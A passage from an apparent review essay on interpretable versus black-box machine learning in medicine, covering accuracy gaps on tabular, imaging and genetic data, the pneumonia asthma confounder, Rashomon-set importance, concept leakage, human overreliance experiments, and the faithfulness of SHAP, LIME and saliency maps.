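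Simpler models can do much worse. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, tested logistic regression and single decision trees against XGBoost on seven datasets. Their measure, macro F1, combines how many members of a class the model finds with how many of its positive calls are right, then averages over the classes. A perfect score is 1. The largest losses were on datasets with more than two classes:

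| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

The choice of readable model matters on the car data. The tree is nearly as accurate as XGBoost, but logistic regression is not, because the labels come from nested rules about price, comfort and safety that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. On the gesture data, neither model comes close to XGBoost. Elhadri and colleagues did not test an EBM on any of these datasets, so the table may overstate the accuracy lost by using a readable model.

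The researchers' own model, XNNTab, scored 0.634 on the gestures and 0.878 on forest cover. It is a neural network that adds up learned features, and a separate method then looks for a rule to describe each feature. They call it fully interpretable, but a forest-cover prediction uses 115 active features on average. They also acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and sometimes incomplete. One rule for an income dataset covers only 24% of the people who strongly activate its feature. XNNTab's scores are therefore weak evidence that a readable model can match XGBoost.

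### Tabular foundation models

An interpretable model that matches XGBoost may still be less accurate than the best black box, because some tabular foundation models now score higher than XGBoost. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A hospital gives it the records of past patients, with their outcomes, and the record of a new patient, and it makes a prediction without further training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score on 49 general datasets of 0.854 for TabPFN, the best-known model of this kind, and 0.828 for XGBoost. As of November 2026, a newer one, Kumo-Tabular, was winning 94.6% of its head-to-head comparisons on the TabArena leaderboard published in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods and 51 datasets.

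Results on clinical data are less dramatic. In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with twelve established methods on twelve tasks, including cancer survival and hereditary hearing loss. The best established method beat TabPFN on ten tasks, mostly by less than two points, and on those ten it was always a tree ensemble. The comparison somewhat favors the established methods, because the researchers picked the best of twelve for each task and TabPFN could not make full use of the largest groups of patients. The comparison also included logistic regression and a single decision tree, but neither came first on any task.

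Several studies compare logistic regression with TabPFN. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) averages results over 16 health datasets. *Interpretable machine learning for prediction of leptomeningeal metastasis in lung adenocarcinoma* is about the spread of lung cancer to the membranes around the brain, and *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN* uses ten inputs from a small group of patients. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) includes nine clinical classification tasks, and the gap is by far the largest on the kidney data.

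| Data | Logistic regression | Tree ensemble | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 health datasets, average | 0.857 | 0.854 (XGBoost) | 0.870 |
| Lung cancer | 0.833 | 0.798 (XGBoost) | 0.842 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.728 | 0.787 (random forest) | 0.822 |
| Kidney data | 0.688 | Not listed | 0.818 |

On the other eight tasks in the study with the kidney data, logistic regression stayed within two points of TabPFN and was ahead on two tasks. A gap of one or two points seems typical, but a hospital cannot assume it will see the same gap on its own problem. XGBoost averaged slightly below logistic regression, but Tanna and colleagues ran it with fixed settings, and a well-tuned version might have matched or beaten logistic regression.

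Neither Shaktah and colleagues nor Tanna and colleagues tested an EBM, so the most relevant comparison for this argument comes from general data. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranks six models by their errors in predicting quantities. TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, the EBM 2.26 and XGBoost 3.30, where 1 is best. The researchers chose the EBM's four interactions by analyzing TabPFN, which gave the EBM some help. They also used small tables, with fewer than 2,000 records and fewer than ten inputs. The ranks do not give the size of the gap, but they suggest that an EBM can be more accurate than XGBoost on small tables and still less accurate than a foundation model such as TabPFN.

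Foundation models may also be more complicated than they need to be. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half of the main processing layers in eight such models with a single linear calculation. The median drop in performance across 163 general datasets was at most 0.2 points. The smaller models need less computation, but a person still cannot follow the remaining layers.

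### Images and signals

A scan can be analysed as a table once someone has turned the image into measurements, as in the heart-scan dataset SPECTF. *RAD-TFM* (2026) gives results for two versions of this dataset. On one, logistic regression scored 0.780 and TabPFN scored 0.852. On the other, they scored 0.928 and 0.935. The gap was therefore about seven points on one version and less than one on the other, even though the two had nearly the same kind of input.

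Most black-box models for medical scans work directly on the pixels, and the interpretable alternatives are usually neural networks too. IAIA-BL, which assesses breast lesions on mammograms, works by comparing images with examples. Grote and Buchholz describe models of this type as nearly as accurate as the best models.

AsymMirai, which Rudin and several colleagues published in 2024, gives a clearer measurement because it can be compared directly with Mirai, the black-box model it is based on. Mirai is a neural network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next few years. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's early layers but bases its prediction on differences between matching areas of the left and right breasts, and it shows where the largest difference is. AsymMirai had an AUROC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years,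 compared with 0.71. The loss of 0.05 in each case is much larger than the average loss on tabular data. AsymMirai is also only partly interpretable, since a radiologist can see which areas differ but not how the early layers turned them into numbers.

Guo (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Medical Applications*, describes a model that explains its readings of brain recordings by showing similar cases, and reports that it matches expert-level performance. This result compares the model with people, and a black box trained on the same recordings might do better than both the model and the experts.

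### Genes and molecules

Genetic data can have thousands of inputs and only a few hundred patients. *RAD-TFM* includes ten datasets in which models use gene activity to distinguish tumor samples from different organs. On average, logistic regression scored 0.913 on them, CatBoost 0.971 and standard TabPFN 0.970. Two datasets account for about two-thirds of the gap between logistic regression and CatBoost. In the worse of the two, models had to distinguish samples from the omentum (a fold of tissue in the abdomen) from all others, and logistic regression scored 0.711 while TabPFN scored 0.986. On most of the other datasets, logistic regression was within 0.04 of CatBoost.

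A logistic regression with thousands of weights is hard to read, and these scores do not show how accurate a model using only a short list of genes would be. It might be more accurate, because a model with fewer weights is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

None of the datasets used by Krishnamoorthy or by Elhadri and colleagues include molecular structures as inputs. The near-ties they report are therefore no reason to expect an EBM to match a graph network, which learns from a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them. To use an EBM, a chemist would have to describe each molecule by properties such as its weight and how readily it dissolves in fat. If activity depends on an arrangement of atoms that these properties leave out, the EBM cannot recover it. A useful comparison would give both models the same molecules and test them on chemical families that neither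 had seen, since a drug company mostly needs predictions for new compounds.

### Whether an EBM with thousands of entries is readable

The smallest gaps in these comparisons depend on counting EBMs as readable. In Krishnamoorthy's study, the average EBM on real data had 2,278 entries in its lookup tables, more than the number of leaves in the average XGBoost model. If readability meant having few components, XGBoost would be more readable than the EBM.

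The count is misleading for someone checking one prediction. The diabetes dataset has eight inputs, and Krishnamoorthy allowed each EBM five two-input terms, so the model looks up 13 numbers for each patient and adds them to a starting value. An XGBoost model with 200 trees adds up 200 numbers, and finding each one can require checking four conditions. The whole EBM is also manageable to review, because its entries form eight curves and five grids. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that entries, leaves and rules are not equivalent units, and suggests that timing people as they use the models would give a better comparison.

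EBMs can be much larger than this. The standard software now allows five two-input terms per input by default, so a model with 21 inputs could have 105 grids as well as 21 curves. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the shapes are also often hard to interpret or compare with medical knowledge because they have irregular contours and sudden jumps. Koike's alternative uses 15 terms, each a single smooth hill or valley.

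On 70,692 diabetes records, Koike's model had an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.825 for plain logistic regression, 0.829 for an EBM without two-input terms and 0.831 for an EBM with them. A model for these data could therefore leave out the two-input terms, and probably the single-input curves as well, and lose less than 0.01 in AUROC. On bicycle rental data, by contrast, removing the two-input terms doubled the EBM's typical error, and the error of Koike's model was about a third higher than that of the full EBM. Builders can check whether the two-input terms are worth including by fitting the model with and without them.

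An EBM with a few dozen curves and a handful of grids is readable in the sense used here, because a person can trace any prediction and inspect every part of the model. A person can still trace any prediction of an EBM with 105 grids, but few doctors would have time to inspect every part. Even the smaller EBM is much more complex than a five-item scorecard, so its near-tie with LightGBM is not evidence that a scorecard would do as well.

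Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, make a foundation model readable in a more limited way. Their version predicts a weighted average of past outcomes. If it gave weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three past patients and only the first had died, the predicted risk of death would be 50%. They report accuracy on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A doctor could look up the three patients, but nobody can follow how the neural network calculates their similarity to the new one.

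### What a gap costs in missed cases

Suppose a program screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. A black box with a sensitivity of 0.90 finds 90 of them, and a readable model with a sensitivity of 0.88 finds 88. Specificity, the share of healthy people a model correctly clears, affects more people because 9,900 of those screened are healthy. If it is one percentage point lower, 99 more of them get a false alarm.

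The number of cases a program misses depends on its threshold as well as its AUROC. A rough conversion from AUROC to missed cases is possible if we assume that the scores of sick and healthy people follow two bell curves of equal width. The table shows this conversion for some of the gaps above, with the threshold set so that 10% of healthy people get a false alarm.

| Comparison | AUROC | Cases found out of 100 | Extra cases missed |
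|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM and EBM, 24 datasets | 0.909 and 0.908 | 72.9 and 72.5 | 0.4 |
| LightGBM and RuleFit, 24 datasets | 0.909 and 0.900 | 72.9 and 70.3 | 2.6 |
| Mirai and AsymMirai, one-year risk | 0.84 and 0.79 | 55.0 and 44.4 | 10.6 |
| TabPFN and logistic regression, kidney data | 0.818 and 0.688 | 50.1 and 27.8 | 22.3 |

In this program, the average difference between LightGBM and an EBM would amount to less than one additional missed case, and many hospitals would accept that in return for a model they can check. A program would need a much better reason to use AsymMirai instead of Mirai.

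Small losses in accuracy are also hard to detect. If 1% of people have the disease, a study of 10,000 people would include about 100 cases. The standard error of a sensitivity near 0.90 would then be about three percentage points, so the study could easily miss the difference between 0.90 and 0.88. If each model screened a separate group, a study would need about 3,800 cases per group, or about 380,000 people in each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Testing both models on the same people would require fewer. Yet a national program that screened a million people would miss about 200 more cases with the less sensitive model.

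## What a readable model still does not guarantee

A hospital can read every part of a model and still be wrong to trust it. Reading the model shows what it computes, but not whether the pattern it learned holds when doctors act on its predictions. Rudin and colleagues similarly write that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself".

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method was less accurate but produced readable rules. According to one rule, which surprised the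 team, a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, yet they thought the lower death rate among patients with asthma was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. Fast, aggressive treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that made them appear to be at low risk.

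The team inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma pattern, because it was more accurate than the model that revealed the pattern and was trained on the same data. Nobody had seen the pattern inside the network itself. They could have fixed the asthma problem in several ways, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns it had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk, because they could correct that weight by hand.

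About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of the project's patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They fitted a GAM with ten two-input terms to 9,847 of the records and tested it on the other 4,352. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest. One of its 56 graphs showed asthma lowering the risk of death. Because the model adds its terms together, an editor can change one graph and leave the rest alone. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph. Suppose the term is −0.3 and a patient's total is −2.5, which gives a predicted risk of 7.6%. Deleting the term raises the predicted risk to 10%, and redrawing it at +0.3 raises it to 13%. Hospitals had treated most of the asthma patients aggressively, so the data cannot show which figure is right. The new value has to come from medical judgement.

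Deleting the asthma term after training is different from deleting the asthma column beforehand. Caruana warns that removing the column does not solve the problem. This is probably because related inputs, such as wheezing, would take over part of asthma's effect, and the error would be harder to notice in their curves.

An edit can also lower the model's test accuracy. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the test patients with asthma had received the same fast treatment, so a model gains accuracy by calling them low-risk. Choosing between the versions by test accuracy could therefore favor the more dangerous one. However, the unedited model is better for an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care.

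### A confounder that no doctor recognises

The GAM also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana later added heart disease. Earlier and more aggressive care is again the suspected cause. The team in the 1990s had missed these patterns because the rule-learning method happened not to produce rules about them. The logistic regression may have contained them too, so choosing a readable model did not guarantee that anyone would notice them.

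The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted a firm medical belief. Suppose hospitals had also routinely sent patients with low sodium to intensive care, which lowered their death rate to the average. The sodium curve would be flat, and a doctor reviewing it might conclude that sodium did not matter much. A hospital using the model would then send some of these patients home, and might not notice the error until patients died. Testing the model on more past records would not expose the problem, because the patients in those records had received intensive care.

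The real curves have similar oddities. Most patients have a urea value of 0, which means nobody measured it or someone assumed it was normal. The model gives these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors did not order the test for people who looked well. If a hospital calculated the score before ordering blood tests, every patient would get that reduction. The age curve also jumps at 67, perhaps because of retirement, and at 86, perhaps because doctors treat people over 85 differently, but Caruana and colleagues could not rule out overfitting or the influence of other variables.

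Larger models are harder to review. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its AUROC was 0.783, against 0.784 for the best black box they tested. To show that the model was readable, they presented the six most important terms for each of three patients. Anyone could in principle read the other terms, but a dangerous pattern among them would go unnoticed until someone read them.

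People's expectations also affect what they notice. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* reports a 2022 field experiment in which decision-makers read lists of important inputs as if they described causes, and their existing beliefs influenced that reading, which led to confirmation bias. A doctor may therefore question only the curves that look wrong, even if the ones that look right also reflect how hospitals treated their patients.

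### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even without a confounder, one model's curve would be weak evidence about a disease, because an equally accurate model may have a different curve. Urea and creatinine, for example, are kidney tests that tend to rise together. In this hypothetical example, their correlation is 0.95, and each result is expressed in standard deviations from its average. The four models below start from −2.2 on the log-odds scale and add the two weighted test results.

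| Model | Urea weight | Creatinine weight | Risk if both are 1 above average | Risk if urea is 2 above and creatinine 1 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 20% | 35% |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 20% | 20% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% | 27% |
| D | 1.2 | −0.4 | 20% | 45% |

The difference between a patient's two results has a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 0.32

so models A and B typically differ by about 0.8 × 0.32, or 0.25, on the log-odds scale. A study of a few hundred patients would struggle to tell which was more accurate. Yet someone reading model A would think that creatinine is irrelevant, and someone reading model D would think that high creatinine protects patients. The choice of model also matters for unusual patients. Bleeding in the gut can raise urea much more than creatinine, and the last column shows how far the predictions for such a patient can diverge.

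Rudin and colleagues found similar disagreements in real loan data. They scrambled one input at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling a measure of the share of available credit in use raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but did not change the loss of an interpretable additive model. The two models had almost the same AUROC, at 0.801 and 0.806.

More data can make explanations from different models more consistent. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, compared SHAP explanations from several of the most accurate models on five datasets, including a diabetes dataset and the Framingham heart study. Explanations varied widely when the models had fewer than 128 training records, and they gradually converged as the number grew. Bagging, which averages models trained on resampled data, often increased agreement further. But explanations that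 agree can still be wrong. With enough pneumonia records, for example, the explanations from every good model might show asthma lowering the risk of death.

### Measuring importance across the Rashomon set

Researchers can measure an input's importance across all the near-best models, called the Rashomon set, instead of in just one. The simplest summary is a range from the input's lowest importance in any of these models to its highest. In the kidney example, model B does not depend on urea at all, while model D depends on it heavily, so urea's range runs from zero to a high value. If an input's range starts well above zero, every near-best model in the class depends on it.

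An input's range of importance across similarly accurate models can change when a few records change. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by resampling the data many times. For each resampled dataset, the method finds the Rashomon set, the group of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, and calculates the input's importance in every model. It then combines the results into one distribution, so a reader can see how often the input mattered instead of relying on one model's score.

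Researchers applied the method to 74,031 HIV-infected cells to look for genes that affect how active the virus is. Drugs aimed at such genes might expose dormant virus. Using sparse decision trees, they found that the little-studied gene LINC00486 was the most important, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. They also identified three genes that earlier research had linked to HIV: PDE4D, HNRNPA2B1 and MALAT1. Most other genes had very low importance, which left a much shorter list of candidates for experiments.

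The three known genes are encouraging, but the result for LINC00486 is a lead that still needs a laboratory test. All the cells came from two donors, so resampling them cannot show whether the ranking would hold for a third. A low score is also hard to interpret when one gene can replace another in a model. Either gene may then be unnecessary in many good models, just as urea is unnecessary in model B, even though both are involved in the biology.

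Summarizing many models does not remove a confounder that affects them all. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for not accounting for unmeasured variables and proposes a way to consider those variables together with the Rashomon set. The speed of treatment was one such variable in the pneumonia data, so a summary of every good model could have shown that asthma was reliably important without showing why.

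### Concepts and prototypes that mislead

Some image models are readable only at certain steps, so they can fail in ways that a scorecard cannot. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on several named concepts, such as "irregular border" for a photograph of a mole. A simple final step then combines the scores into a diagnosis. Doctors can read the concepts, but not the neural network that scores them.

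Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information that its name does not describe. Suppose two moles both have irregular borders, and the network scores the benign one 0.93 for "irregular border" and the cancerous one 0.97. A doctor would read both scores as "yes". If the final step gives this concept a weight of 50, the difference of 0.04 adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of cancer by about seven. The network could have based that difference on color, a ruler in the photograph or anything else that helps it predict the diagnosis.

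Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in a 2021 paper, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. In one test, a model scored handwritten digits only on whether they were a 4 and whether they were a 5. The scores still helped predict whether other digits were odd or even. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the information hidden in the decimals, but it can reduce accuracy because the decimals also express real uncertainty.

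More recent work tries to make the list of concepts shorter and more accurate. *Clarity* (2026) studies models that use only some of the available concepts, and proposes a measure of how clear their explanations are. For a photograph of chaparral, a type of dry shrubland, 13 concepts were correct. One model selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, while another selected 54, only 11 of them correct. Any of the second model's 43 wrong concepts could affect its prediction. This does not prove leakage, but it shows that the concepts a model names can be wrong. A short list is easier to check, though even a correct concept's score can carry hidden information.

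Users can also change a concept by hand and see how this affects the prediction. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that experts made these changes about as often to adjust features as to correct errors. Lay people made more changes when the model was inaccurate. Such tests could reveal a concept that does not behave as its name suggests, but according to the study, they may be impractical because users have to repeat them themselves.

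Prototype models have a similar weakness. They compare parts of a new image with stored examples, and a radiologist might see a suspicious mass beside an earlier one that looks much like it. But the network compares lists of numbers computed from the images through many layers of processing, so it may have matched the masses for brightness or scanner noise instead of shape. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues found that deliberately altered images, and even the marks left by ordinary JPEG compression, could mislead a prototype network about which images were similar.

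Removing misleading signals before the network can use them can reduce the risk. Guo developed a method for wearable heart monitors that finds the parts of a recording corrupted by movement, so that later analysis can exclude them. Guo also based a network's internal representation on physiology, which made detection of an irregular heartbeat more robust across different patients and sensors. Both methods give a network fewer irrelevant features to match, but they do not show a doctor why two recordings count as similar, and neither was designed as a test of prototype models.

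### Whether people notice a transparent model's mistakes

People may miss a model's obvious mistake even when they can see its whole formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2021). Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight inputs. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw it as a black box. The predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in every version, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

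In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the transparent two-input model guessed its predictions best, with an average error of $132,000, compared with $239,000 for people who saw the eight-input black box. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their own estimates.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the estimate less than people using a black box did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the United States, gave the same result.

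The difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed weights had distracted people from the unusual apartment, and that estimating first had made them look at it more carefully. They tested the idea with another 800 people, about 200 in each group, by warning some of them that an apartment was unusual. These are the average estimates for two apartments that the model had overpriced, so lower figures mean larger corrections:

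| Apartment | Transparent, no warning | Black box, no warning | Transparent, warning | Black box, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.43M | $1.32M | $1.27M | $1.27M |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1.03M | $0.92M | $0.89M | $0.84M |

Without the warning, people with the transparent model corrected each price by about $110,000 less. With the warning, corrections did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two presentations. This supports the distraction explanation, although the experiments did not record what people looked at or thought about. The participants were lay people pricing apartments, so the size of the effect may be quite different for doctors reading risk scores.

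Transparency did help the researchers, who could see that the model put an unreasonable value on bathrooms and designed the apartments to expose this. But they were looking for faults, which is a different task from using a model to make one decision after another. The team that found the asthma pattern was also reviewing a model, and had time to ask doctors what the pattern meant.

Later studies have mostly tested related questions instead of repeating these experiments exactly. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) accounted for people's beliefs before they saw a model, and found that interpretable models could lead people to rely on them more than the available information justified. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, the same researchers showed people one model in two forms. People relied more on the simplest form, a score with whole-number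 weights, than on a set of logical rules, and they made more serious errors with it. Replacing the whole-number weights with decimals made people behave much as they did with the rules.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecasting demand for rental bikes had an average error of 108.75 with a transparent model and 115.90 with a black box, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied employees of a large fashion company. MIT Sloan reports that the employees accepted advice more often from a model they could not interpret, partly because it was harder to question. Rejecting advice helps only when the advice is wrong, and these employees made worse decisions with the interpretable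 model.

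## Whether an explanation describes what the model did

A post hoc explanation can misdescribe how a black-box model made a prediction, even when the prediction is right. SHAP, LIME and saliency maps are widely used to produce these explanations in medicine, and all depend on settings that readers rarely see.

### SHAP and its baseline

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats a prediction as a total and divides it among the inputs. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation among the players in a game:

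φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in group S. The sum covers every group that leaves out input i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which those in S come first and input i comes next. The attribution is the average change in the prediction when input i is added, taken over all orderings.

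Suppose a black box predicts a patient's risk of dying from sepsis using age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The predicted risk is 0.10 with neither input known, 0.30 with lactate alone, 0.20 with age alone and 0.60 with both. Lactate adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after age, so its attribution is the average, 0.30. Age adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after lactate, so its attribution is 0.20. The two attributions add up to 0.50, the difference between the prediction with neither input and the prediction with both.

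These numbers do not show how the two inputs interact. A model that always added 0.30 for this lactate value and 0.20 for this age would produce the same attributions. For a patient with the same lactate and a typical age, that model would predict 0.40, while the black box predicts 0.30. A doctor therefore cannot use one patient's attributions to work out the risk for another.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from reference patients, known as the baseline. Suppose the figures above used patients from an ordinary ward. The hospital could instead use intensive care patients, who are about the same age but have higher lactate:

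| | Ward baseline | Intensive care baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither input known | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Risk with lactate alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Risk with age alone | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Risk with both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Attribution for lactate | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Attribution for age | 0.20 | 0.275 |

Age is now far more important than lactate, although the patient, the model and the prediction are the same. Both columns are correct. One explains why this patient's risk is higher than a ward patient's, and the other why it is higher than an intensive care patient's. If a screen shows attributions without naming the baseline, the doctor has to guess which comparison was made.

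Filling gaps with other patients' values can also create impossible patients, such as someone with one person's urea and another's creatinine. The model's predictions for these patients never matter in practice, but they affect the attributions. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) note that adversarial attacks can fool SHAP and repeat the recommendation to exclude unrealistic cases from the calculation. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so software often has to estimate the attributions from a sample.

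### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a short formula to the black box's behavior around one patient. It works in five steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the patient's record.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the patient.
4. Fit a short linear formula to the black box's predictions.
5. Show the weights in that formula as attributions.

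The formula g is the one that minimizes

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the black box's prediction for copy z, π(z) is the weight for that copy's closeness to the patient, and Ω(g) is a penalty for long formulas. For a scan, the method divides the image into patches and makes copies with some of the patches blanked out.

Someone has to choose how close an altered copy of the patient's data must be to the original to count heavily, and this choice can change the explanation. Suppose a black box predicts a 10% risk for any lactate value below 4 and 40% for any value above it, and the patient's value is 3. If nearly all the weight goes to copies with lactate between 2.5 and 3.5, the fitted line is flat and lactate appears irrelevant. If copies between 1 and 6 count heavily, the line slopes upward and lactate appears important. The copies are also generated randomly, so running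 LIME twice can give slightly different feature weights for the same patient.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap that colors the parts of an image according to their importance for a prediction. The simplest kind starts with the model's score for one diagnosis and calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write this as

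E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the image and S is the score. A large value, or gradient, marks a pixel to which the score is sensitive.

Gradients can miss important pixels when a score has leveled off. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 0.9 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, and stays at 0.9 after that. If the pixel's brightness is 0.8, its gradient is zero, even though turning it black would remove the entire score. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x̄ to the real one:

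E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

With a black baseline, the average gradient in this example is 1.125, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives the full 0.9. But a pixel that is already black gets an attribution of zero however the model used it, because x − x̄ is zero. This could matter on a chest X-ray, where air from a collapsed lung shows up as a dark area.

Grad-CAM, one of the most common explanation methods for scans, works at a late layer of the network, where each cell of a coarse grid summarizes a region of the image. It uses gradients to weight the patterns in that layer by their effect on the score, then adds them up and stretches the result over the scan. The grid may have only 14 × 14 cells while the X-ray is about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square more than 140 pixels wide. Guided Backpropagation gives much sharper pictures by discarding negative gradients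 as it works back through the network.

### Randomizing the model

A faithful explanation of a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Heatmaps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Those from Guided Backpropagation and a version of Grad-CAM that incorporates it did not change, so these sharp heatmaps could not have depended on what the network had learned.

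As the researchers randomized more of the network, the signs of Integrated Gradients' attributions became scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize, and the heatmaps still showed recognizable digits. An edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produced pictures much like some of the heatmaps. Looking at a heatmap is therefore a poor way to check whether it describes what the model did.

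Adebayo and colleagues present these tests as a way to reject methods. A method could pass because its heatmap changes completely with the weights, yet still highlight the wrong region. A failure may not be enough to reject a method, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and simple gradients passed.

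### Deleting the important parts

The deletion test hides regions of an image a few at a time, starting with those a heatmap ranks highest, and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. Confidence should fall faster than when the regions are hidden in random order. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 116 test scans and several ways of hiding a patch. The scores below are the average confidence as more of the scan is hidden, so lower is better.

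| Order of deletion | Black patches | White patches | Patches left out of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, no method does much better than random order, and HiResCAM looks useless. This is probably because a scan with black squares is unlike anything the network saw in training, so its confidence drops sharply wherever the squares are. This type of network can also leave patches out of its calculation, which Poolpol and colleagues consider the most principled option. On that test, every method beats random order, two of them by a wide margin. A developer who ran only the black-patch test might have rejected a useful method.

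Another way around the problem is to delete the top-ranked pixels from all the images and train a new network on what remains. Poolpol and colleagues cite a study by Hooker and colleagues that did this and found that several ranking methods performed about as well as a random ranking. The new network has been trained on images with blanked-out pixels, but it may rely on pixels that the original network did not use.

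Deletion can also miss inputs when any one of them is enough to produce the output. Suppose a model raises an alarm if either lactate or blood pressure is abnormal, and a patient has both problems. Deleting either one alone leaves the alarm on, which would suggest that neither mattered.

### Planting a shortcut and comparing methods

Researchers can create a case with a known answer by planting a shortcut. They might add a small mark to every training scan that shows cancer, train a network, and then add the mark to healthy scans. If the predicted risk jumps, the network relies on the mark, and a faithful heatmap must highlight it. The two-object images use the same principle, and their heatmaps did highlight the object that determined the label.

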